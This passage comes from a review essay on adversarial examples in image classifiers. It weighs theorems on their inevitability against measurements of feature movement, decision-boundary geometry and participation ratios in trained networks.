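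Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use an inequality that covers regions of any shape. If a region fills a share $\Phi(\alpha)$ of the cube, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the points within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of it fill at least

$$\Phi\big(\alpha + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\big).$$

For a region with 1% of the volume, $\alpha$ is −2.33, and the share reaches 99% at $\epsilon$ = 1.86. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so the distance is still 1.86 for an image with 150,528 numbers, although the diagonal has grown to 388. If a change of that length is spread evenly over the image, each number moves by 8.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for the smaller image and only 1.2 for the larger.

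### Three theorems and their assumptions about data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a network must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. They proved that if a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10 for a model with a 1% error rate, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.4 apart. Doubling the bound would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

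One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. They trained 60 networks, using three architectures and various amounts of data, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. On this task, then, better features could hardly have increased the distance except by reducing the error rate.

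The theorem applies only to data spread uniformly over a sphere and to models that make some errors. A simpler network with quadratic units, trained on unlimited data, separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient is in the right range. When the network was trained on only a million points, most coefficients were out of range, yet random tests found no errors because a random point mixes all the axes and the deviations average out. An attacker can still find errors by moving along the axes whose coefficients are out of range.

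*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a proof that applies even to classifiers that make no errors. It assumes that a smooth generator turns $d$ random normal numbers into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no class takes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least 83% of images change label under some perturbation no longer than $2L$. If images are rescaled so that a typical one has length of about $\sqrt{d}$, these perturbations are relatively small only when $L$ is much less than $\sqrt{d}$. Their relative size therefore depends on the number of independent ways in which images vary, rather than on the number of pixels.

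Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that mostly agree must share many perturbations. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, a single perturbation of length $2L$ fools both on at least 73% of images. This explains why perturbations transfer between networks, which the simplest version of the discontinuity account does not easily explain. Their theorem also applies to people, so if human vision withstands small perturbations, a smooth generator with many random inputs cannot be a correct model of natural images.

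Shafahi and colleagues allow any distribution on the cube whose density for class $c$ never exceeds $U_c$, where 1 is the density of an even spread. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of another label, with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

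If the data are spread evenly and $\epsilon$ = 1, the formula gives 99.3%, even for a perfect classifier. The same formula holds in the max norm, but there a budget of 1 lets the attacker turn black pixels white, so the result implies very little about the budgets researchers usually test.

The density condition is much stricter than it looks. Suppose a class fills a cube with sides of 0.995 instead of 1. In 3,072 dimensions its density is then about 4.9 million, and at $\epsilon$ = 2 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Even at $\epsilon$ = 10, equivalent to changing every number by 46 on the 0 to 255 scale, reducing the sides to 0.9 is enough to remove the guarantee.

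Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the length of the image vector, stays the same. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers for the larger digits, which they attribute to the training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, which have almost the same dimension, and found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far more vulnerable. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the dimension, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

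### If each class occupies a small part of the space

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that if a classifier is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$, at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a set whose volume is at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$. This bound shrinks exponentially with the dimension $n$. The paper calls such a class "concentrated", but "localised" is less confusing because concentration of measure describes nearly the opposite situation.

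Localisation is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which allows only a small share of each class to lie within $2\epsilon$ of the sets that hold the other classes. A robust classifier then exists, and it assigns to each class every point within $\epsilon$ of that class's set, much like Yang and colleagues' construction for well-separated classes.

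Pal and colleagues' example on the sphere shows how the earlier limit fails. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with its members' distances from that point evenly distributed. The other covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat cut between them is robust to a change of 0.01 for about 90% of the first class and, in high dimensions, almost all of the second. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues' result, because the first class has unbounded density. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't give a general method for finding such classifiers.

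The most direct evidence about which assumption real images meet comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. (They corrected the exponent in the cube theorem, and the formula above includes the correction.) They used three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures labelled by generator (ResynthDB). For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed its volume.

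For VegSeed at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about $e^{-0.80n}$ with $n$ = 3,072, or roughly $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. At that density, the cube theorem gives a guarantee only if the attacker can change a typical pixel value by half its full range. At 96 × 96 pixels, the coefficient in the exponent rose from 0.80 to 2.91, so localisation got stronger with resolution.

These volumes are rough estimates. A box in $n$ dimensions needs more than $n$ images, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or thousand originals. The altered copies may miss much of the variety in a real class. But the margin is enormous, so it seems safe to conclude that real images are localised and that the bounded-density assumption fails badly. It is less certain whether the classes are also separated. Malekzadeh Goradel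 and colleagues consider this generally intractable to test, and Yang and colleagues measured gaps only between images in finite collections.

The reply works less well against Fawzi and colleagues. If $d$ is smaller than the number of pixels, their images already lie on a set with no volume. They are then as localised as possible, and the theorem still holds. A continuous generator produces a connected set of images, with no gap between the classes. The disagreement is about whether the classes are separated and how large $L$ is compared with $\sqrt{d}$, and the volume measurements address neither question.

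### What happens as images get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, with and without defences. They recorded how large a perturbation had to be to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives their results for the most robust network at each resolution, with perturbation sizes converted from mean squared error into the typical change per number and the total Euclidean length.

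| Collection | Change per number (0–255 scale), 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

They conclude that attacks get easier as the dimension grows. This is clearly right if perturbations are measured by the change per number, which is probably the better guide to what a person would notice. However, the larger images needed perturbations of greater Euclidean length. The measurements fall between two cases. If images filled the cube evenly, the length would stay constant and the change per number would fall about sixfold. If the larger images were enlarged copies, as with Shafahi and colleagues' digits, the change per number would stay constant.

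The trend also appeared with CLIP, a pretrained image encoder that the researchers kept fixed. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before encoding it, so learning different features at each resolution can't fully explain the trend. The researchers leave open how much is due to geometry, the data or the networks. Their results therefore don't support the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, but they do show that localisation hasn't protected real classifiers.

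They also prove that forcing a particular wrong label takes a perturbation only slightly larger than forcing any wrong label. If every label covers at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, the extra Euclidean length is about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ in any dimension, or 0.86 for a share of 10%. This theorem again assumes bounded density. In the experiments, the mean squared error for a particular wrong label was 2 to 4 times that for any wrong label, and the ratio usually fell as resolution increased.

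### Why large noise fails where small changes succeed

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric model of the difference Szegedy and colleagues found between the effects of random noise and chosen changes. The model has two overlapping balls of radius 1, one for each class, and a flat boundary halfway between their centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is about as far from the boundary as the centre of its ball is.

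If the centres are 0.05 from the boundary, the points fill the balls evenly and there are 150,528 dimensions, the theorems imply that the classifier is almost always right, but that a chosen change of length 0.1 flips its classification of almost every point. Random noise of length up to 2.5 flips fewer than one in four million, because it mostly cancels out, as it does in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear score. None of these results depends on a discontinuity.

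The noise result doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. For a single point at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary, noise drawn from a ball of radius $\delta$ changes the label with probability at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

So many points are close to the boundary because of the assumed shape of the classes. Sutton and colleagues extend their model to curved boundaries and arbitrary data, but high vulnerability still requires most points to lie near the boundary.

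Real networks behave in the same general way but are much more sensitive to noise than they would be if their boundaries were flat. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Sutton and colleagues found attacks for 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With noise up to five times the length of the attack, 2.6% of the images were misclassified at least once, and with noise up to ten times the length, 41% were. The formula for a flat boundary allows about 0.02% in the second case. Either the attacks were not the shortest possible, or the boundaries curve around the images. For two ImageNet networks, the figures at ten times the length were 2.5% and 1.4%, also far above what a flat boundary would allow. Training on noisy images gave little protection against attacks and greatly reduced accuracy.

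### Perturbations confined to a few dimensions

Attackers who can only query a model often restrict their search to a small set of directions and still succeed. One such attack on ImageNet models changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen numbers out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98% of the time. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why such restricted searches succeed.

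A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space contains about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length. An attacker confined to the subspace can still follow that part of the gradient, but must move about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as far. For a linear classifier through the centre of normally distributed data, with $d$ = 150,528 and $k$ = 388, a perturbation of length about 20 within the subspace flips the classification of 68% of the points on one side of the boundary. A typical input has length 388. Perturbations that random noise almost never produces can therefore still exist in most random subspaces of moderate size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

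The general theorems of Dohmatob and colleagues require that the subspace contain enough of the gradient and that inputs have small margins, meaning a small score relative to the slope. Both conditions are properties of the classifier, so training could help, unlike in the theorems about spheres and cubes. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for networks with random inner weights and for two-layer networks whose weights have barely changed during training. They could not extend the proof to fully trained networks, although attacks on a trained MNIST network succeeded at least as often as the formulas predict. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers the related case of convolutional networks with random weights.

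Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates the existence of a perturbation from an attacker's ability to find it. He assumes that the data lie on a smooth, bounded surface of lower dimension, that no single point has positive probability, and that the classifier's score is continuous. Each input has an "escape energy", the size of the smallest permitted change that takes it to the decision boundary. Inputs with an escape energy of at most $\delta$ form the vulnerable set, and Huang describes how this set's share of the data grows with $\delta$. A separate lemma about the attack's path states that, under a regularity condition, a step at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of steepest descent lowers the score at a rate of at least the slope times $\cos\theta$. Dohmatob and colleagues use the same kind of alignment. Huang offers a framework for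 comparing models and does not try to prove that vulnerability is inevitable.

### What a limit would mean for defences

The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues apply to every function from inputs to labels, including a network with retrained features and an unmodified network behind a filter. Where their assumptions hold, they therefore limit both feature-space and input-space defences. For real images, however, the cube theorem sets no useful limit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The proofs therefore don't favour either type of defence or show that either must fail.

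Fawzi and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal form of purification, which replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. Suppose the original classifier gives a generated image the same label after every change shorter than $r$ that leads to another generated image. With purification, the label stays the same after every change shorter than $r/2$, including changes that lead to images the generator can't produce. This is because the replacement is no farther from the perturbed input than the original image is, so it is at most twice the perturbation's length from the original.

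Purification cannot raise $r$, because it leaves generated images unchanged. It also would not remove the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found, since their search never left the data sphere. To remove such errors, a defender has to change how the classifier labels genuine data.

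## Measurements of how features move under perturbation

The proofs do not establish whether trained networks map neighbouring inputs to distant features. To find out, researchers have perturbed the inputs of ordinary trained networks and measured how the features moved.

### A robot that rejects unfamiliar features

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, studied the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network, so it uses a fixed one, trained on ImageNet, to turn each 128 × 128 picture into 4,096 features. A separate, much simpler classifier assigns the label and learns from the teacher's corrections. The pictures showed 28 objects, four each of seven kinds such as cups and plates.

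The researchers tried three classifiers on the same features. The first was a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. The second gave each class a score that falls with distance from its training examples. The third used the same scores but left a picture unlabelled if no class scored above zero, in which case the robot could ask its teacher. This rule is meant to catch attacks that end in "blind spots", regions of feature space that the classifier assigns to a class even though they contain no training examples.

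Their attack keeps increasing the wrong class's lead after the first wrong label, until it has used the whole budget. As the budget grew, the two classifiers without the rule lost accuracy at similar rates, and the one with the rule lost it more slowly. For very small perturbations its accuracy rose, probably because the attacked pictures landed in blind spots and the rule rejected them. Larger perturbations moved the features into regions full of another class's examples, where the rule accepted them. A stricter threshold helped, but it also rejected more genuine pictures.

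Biggio and Roli's argument that only changes to the deeper layers will help depends on this result. But Melis and colleagues infer from the rule's failure that the attacked features had become indistinguishable from genuine ones, and don't report how close those features came to the other class's examples.

Random perturbations of Euclidean length 10 moved the features by 0.022 on average, and adversarial perturbations of the same length moved them by 2.386, about 108 times as far. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation of length 10 changes each value by only 0.045 on average, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file.

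Like the expansion ratio, the factor of 108 doesn't show that the features are discontinuous. A linear map that responded equally to four directions of the 49,152-dimensional input and ignored the rest would give a factor of 111. We would also need the distance between classes in the same units, which Melis and colleagues don't give.

### Making one photograph's features match another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, supplied this comparison. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, then searched for a slightly altered source whose features were as close as possible to the guide's:

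$$\min_{x'} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x_{\text{guide}})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

The search does not use labels. With $\delta$ = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the altered photograph still looked like the source, and no trace of the guide was visible in it. In tests of 100 random pairs at the layer with 4,096 features, Caffenet, a version of AlexNet, never gave the altered photograph the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

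The features also ended up among those of genuine photographs. In 71 of the 100 cases, the altered photograph and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours from the guide's class. For GoogLeNet the figure was 87. In a larger test with over 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the altered photographs stayed closer to their source than two photographs of the source's class typically are to each other.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is the most direct evidence for the third premise of the discontinuity argument, because they could produce neighbouring inputs with distant features on demand. At $\delta$ = 10, the distance between the altered photograph's features and the guide's was on average 12% of the distance between the source's and the guide's. The alteration had therefore moved the features, on average, at least 88% of the distance between the features of two unrelated photographs.

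Suppose, for illustration, that two unrelated photographs typically differ by 80 steps per number. The guide is then at least eight times as far from the source as the altered photograph is, and the features change at least seven times as fast on the way to the altered photograph as on the way to the guide. This difference in rate is a jump in the relative sense that matters to an attacker, but it doesn't require an extreme Lipschitz constant, because much of the effect comes from adding up small changes to 154,587 numbers.

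Sabour and colleagues also tested the linear account by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source and searching for the best perturbation under that approximation. The resulting photographs were still at least 80% as far from the guide as the source had been, so the slope at the source is a poor predictor of where these features lie, and the search has to follow the slope as it changes. However, this is a stricter test of the linear account than a label attack would be, because the search must match 4,096 numbers at once, whereas changing a label only requires closing one score gap.

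Ordinary attacks don't usually end in such places. When Sabour and colleagues searched only for a wrong label, the features of the resulting images were less typical of genuine photographs and lay further from their nearest neighbours. An attacker who looks for the steep places can find them, but one who only wants a wrong label can often stop earlier.

### The same effect without training

According to the discontinuity argument, the discontinuities come from compression and from training that separates the classes. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on copies of Caffenet with random weights, which had not been trained to separate classes. The table gives the remaining distance between the altered photograph's features and the guide's, as a share of the original distance.

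| Largest change per number (0–255 scale) | Trained | Random, orthogonal | Random, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With orthogonal random weights, which stretch inputs evenly within each layer, the results are almost the same as for the trained network. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible, which fits the theorems about random networks. But movement is measured relative to the distance between two photographs' features, so if a random network gives all photographs similar features, a small absolute movement will cover most of that distance. The result is therefore compatible with Khromov and Singh's finding that training makes networks steeper.

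Compression doesn't predict the results well either. One stage of Caffenet has 186,624 numbers, more than the input's 154,587, and the next stage has only 43,264. At $\delta$ = 10, the remaining distance was 66% at both stages. It was much smaller at the layer with 4,096 features, but that layer is also much deeper.

For some small images, including handwritten digits, the search worked only with changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It often failed at the 4,096-feature layer of a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. Near-discontinuities of this size are therefore common in networks for large photographs, but not universal.

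### Large regions that share an answer

A network that compresses its input can also go wrong in another way. If a smooth function reduces 3,072 numbers to 640, the inputs that share a given set of features typically form a surface with at least 2,432 dimensions. Such a surface can stretch across the whole input space and pass close to unrelated images. On this picture, wrong answers lie in enormous regions, one for each class, rather than in small gaps scattered around the correct answers, and every image is close to several of these regions.

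Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure these regions. For each class they considered the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from an image of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how widely the resulting images were spread, using the participation ratio

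$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction the ratio is 1, and if it is equal in all 3,072 directions the ratio is 3,072.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second estimate, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

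Larger images gave similar results. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 80%, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used all images whose encoding was sufficiently similar to that of a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The ratio was over 135,000, and it was about the same for a string of random letters as for a meaningful phrase. The sampled images looked like noise to a person.

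Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a set spread over nearly all of the input space must come close to every point in it, and illustrate this with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions placed at random in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

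$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and there are $D-d$ such directions. The second term is whatever distance is left in the ellipsoid's own directions.

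For $D$ = 3,072, two random images have an expected squared distance of 512. A thin ellipsoid is hardly any closer, at about 500, while Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Their formula gives only about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. All of these distances are larger than an attack needs, since a perturbation of 8/255 per number has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, or 3.0 when squared. The model therefore explains why spread reduces distance, but not why the distance is so small in real networks.

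Their main evidence is a comparison of 18 published CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios, although nobody had trained them to reduce the ratio. The most robust networks had ratios of about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the confident set grew from near zero for the ordinary network to about 600 for the sets with the least spread. For one class, the researchers also started from natural images, and the distances were slightly smaller and correlated with those from noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

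In the most robust networks, a few classes with unusually low ratios produced samples that a person can recognise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, these classes were horses (with a ratio of 140), dogs (133) and deer (80).

### What the participation ratio measures

The word "dimension" is misleading here. A network's confidence is a continuous function of the input, so if one image has a confidence above 90%, all images close enough to it do too. The set of images above 90% therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and fragile networks, whenever it contains an image that isn't at the edge of the permitted pixel range. The networks differ in how widely the sampled points are spread.

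That spread depends on the starting points. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, and if the confident set is close by, a sample barely moves before entering it. For $N$ images of pure noise in $D$ dimensions, the participation ratio is about $D/(1 + D/N)$. With a million images, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10's dimensions and about 131,000 for ImageNet's, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the undefended networks. We can infer from their figures that confident answers lie close to noise, but very little else about the shape of the set.

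A linear classifier would give a ratio nearly as high. Moving noise along the direction of the classifier's weights until it reaches the threshold removes the variation in that direction and leaves the variation in the other 3,071 directions unchanged. A ratio near the maximum is therefore not evidence against the linear account.

The comparison with human vision is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compared all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with only the natural photographs of that class. If we add faint noise to a photograph of a cat, in any of the 3,072 directions, a person still sees a cat, so the set of images that people would confidently call cats also has full dimension. Nobody has sampled that set in the way that Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks. Still, people clearly don't see cats in noise, so their set must differ greatly from the network's.

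I put more weight on the low ratios of the robust networks, because they can't be left over from the starting noise. Those networks become confident only after the search has put a lot of common structure into the image. But the fixed threshold makes the comparison harder to interpret. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a confidence of 95% or more, whereas robust ones give 60 to 70%, so the 90% threshold selects fairly typical inputs for an ordinary network and extreme ones for a robust network. Some of the correlation might disappear if each network's threshold were based on its usual confidence.

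A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, fourteen times that of the largest perturbation the usual budget allows. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy still misclassifies 29% of test images under attack. An attacker only has to cross the nearest decision boundary to cause an error, and that boundary can be much closer than any region of high confidence.

### Pockets or broad regions

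Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the decision boundary in different directions from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. They then measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

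In most cases, the boundary was not much further away between the directions that the search found than along them. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as the number of directions increased, and for the ordinarily trained network the perturbations were still hard to see after 50. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the isolated pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues proposed, because such pockets should have put the boundary much further away between the directions. It also agrees with the success of attacks confined to random subspaces, which Dohmatob and colleagues explained.

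The evidence covers only part of the space. Fifty directions are under 2% of the 3,072, and the results leave out mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, the boundary was within range for as few as 40% of mixtures. The search can also miss the shortest perturbation, so the true distances may be smaller. The results still count against the idea of tiny isolated pockets, but they don't show how far the nearby region extends.

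Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. In ordinarily trained networks, it was more curved where it separated an image from its adversarial copies than where it separated two test images. On average it bent away from the image. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that boundaries curve around the images, which could explain Sutton and colleagues' noise results, but the two groups studied different networks.

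Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the inputs and flattened it. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or the accuracy on clean images. This suggests that the way a network compresses its input does not make nearby boundaries inevitable.

### Holes in the pattern of activity

*Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2019) treats a network processing an image as a graph whose nodes are the input pixels and the network's units. The strength of each connection is the size of the unit's activity times the weight. The paper then uses persistent homology, a method that adds the connections from strongest to weakest and records which connected pieces appear and how long they last before merging.

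Gebhart and Schrater use "hole" to mean a place where a unit's output is zero, so that later layers lose whatever it would have passed on. They argue that attackers push the evidence for the correct class into such holes. This is closer to the excessive invariance Jacobsen and colleagues described than to a discontinuity, because a hole hides changes rather than amplifying them. Gebhart and Schrater recorded only connected pieces, so their experiments don't measure holes in the usual topological sense either.

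They compared unaltered and attacked images on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one convolutional network, the recorded pieces together contained an average of 1,825 nodes for unaltered digits and between 3,285 and 3,724 for three kinds of attack. The average was 3,387 for digits with enough random noise to cause an error, so the size of the pieces doesn't distinguish an attack from heavy noise. A measure of how tightly the pieces are connected worked better in this network, at 0.82 for unaltered digits, 0.39 to 0.48 for the attacks and 0.85 for noise.

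More surprisingly, a linear classifier trained on the graphs of unaltered digits recovered the true label of 88% of digits attacked with PGD, all of which the network had misclassified. Gebhart and Schrater conclude that the network's overall pattern of activity retains the image's meaning. But their graphs include the connections from the input pixels, and the attacked digits still look like the originals, so the classifier may be getting much of its information from the image itself. Sabour and colleagues found that early layers still resemble the source while later ones resemble the guide, which would also explain the recovery without invoking holes.

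Persistent homology is hard to apply directly to the input space. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, attribute this to concentration of measure, which makes most distances nearly equal, so methods that rely on differences in distance can detect little. Gebhart and Schrater avoid that problem by using connection strengths, but their method requires so much computation that they only tried it on small networks.

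### Do geometric measures predict robustness?

If steep or distant features cause the vulnerability, larger feature movements should accompany more successful attacks. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) presents two-dimensional plots of the features of clean and attacked digits, taken from the layer before the final decision. The attacked clusters move further from the clean ones as the perturbation budget grows, most visibly for the digits 0, 2 and 6. At every budget, the shift was less visible for the max-norm attack than for either the fast gradient sign method or a Euclidean attack. Plots like these distort distances, so they are better for spotting a trend than for measuring it.

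*PASA-KV* (2026) gives a more exact comparison for a model that turns camera images into actions. For each of the model's 30 layers, it measures how far an attack at that layer moved two kinds of internal vector and how badly the model then failed at its task. Across the layers, the correlations between movement and failure were 0.32 for one kind of vector and 0.53 for the other. A layer's vectors could move a long way without much effect if the part of the model that chooses actions hardly used the changed content. Similarly, in image classifiers, only movement along $w_j - w_c$ can close the score gap.

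Burfitt and colleagues estimated the volume of the decision boundary by sampling random points and using the fast gradient sign method to check whether the boundary was close to each. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate on clean images. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied between tasks. The convolutional result supports the idea that simpler boundaries generalise better, but a network can have high clean accuracy and no robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues' ordinary network did.

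Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. During attacks with a budget of 0.1, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose to similar levels, 0.388 and 0.440. But when the attack budget was 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is.

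The comparison mixes two budgets. At 0.1, where Durgule recorded the losses, the robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar losses. The result still shows that behaviour at one budget can be a poor guide to behaviour at another. The gradient finding is more informative. At the first step of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A perfectly straight path would give 1, so the network trained at 0.2 had the less regular slope, even though it was more robust.

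Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks best. But robust accuracy is based on how many images go through all the steps without an error, so the step count is closer to a more detailed version of robust accuracy than to an independent predictor of it.

The measures that do correlate with robustness are the spread of confident inputs and the distance and curvature of the boundary. In each case, though, the robust networks were trained differently from the fragile ones. Adversarial training penalises wrong answers near each training image, which can push boundaries away, flatten them, lower the network's confidence and reduce the participation ratio all at once. The measures would then correlate with robustness even if changing one of them alone had no effect on it.

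The participation ratio gives some reason to suspect this. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its ratio was still 3,016 for frogs and at least 1,397 for every class. That network had gained much of the robustness of the best ones, while its confident samples still looked like noise. To show that a smaller spread produces robustness, someone would have to reduce the spread directly, without training on perturbed images, and then attack the resulting network.

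## Experiments on what perturbations exploit

Several groups have tested whether adversarial perturbations exploit flaws in the learned mapping or the same patterns that make a network accurate. They did this by changing the training data, the input directions the network can use, or the number of features it has.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the second answer. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of every input:

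$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

For example, suppose each input has a label $y = \pm 1$ and consists of two numbers. The first averages $y$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages $0.1y$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is smaller but more reliable, because its average is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + 40x_2$ and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2 cuts that to 9%, mostly by reversing the sign of the second number. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time, and 79% under the same attack. The more vulnerable classifier is linear and makes the best possible use of the data, so it has no flaw to repair apart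 from the vulnerability itself.

### Training on relabelled images

To find out whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10.

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50.
2. They perturbed each training image towards the next class on the list, so that the network saw a cat as a deer. The Euclidean budget was 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
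3. They relabelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set shows cats labelled "deer" and is wrong throughout.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

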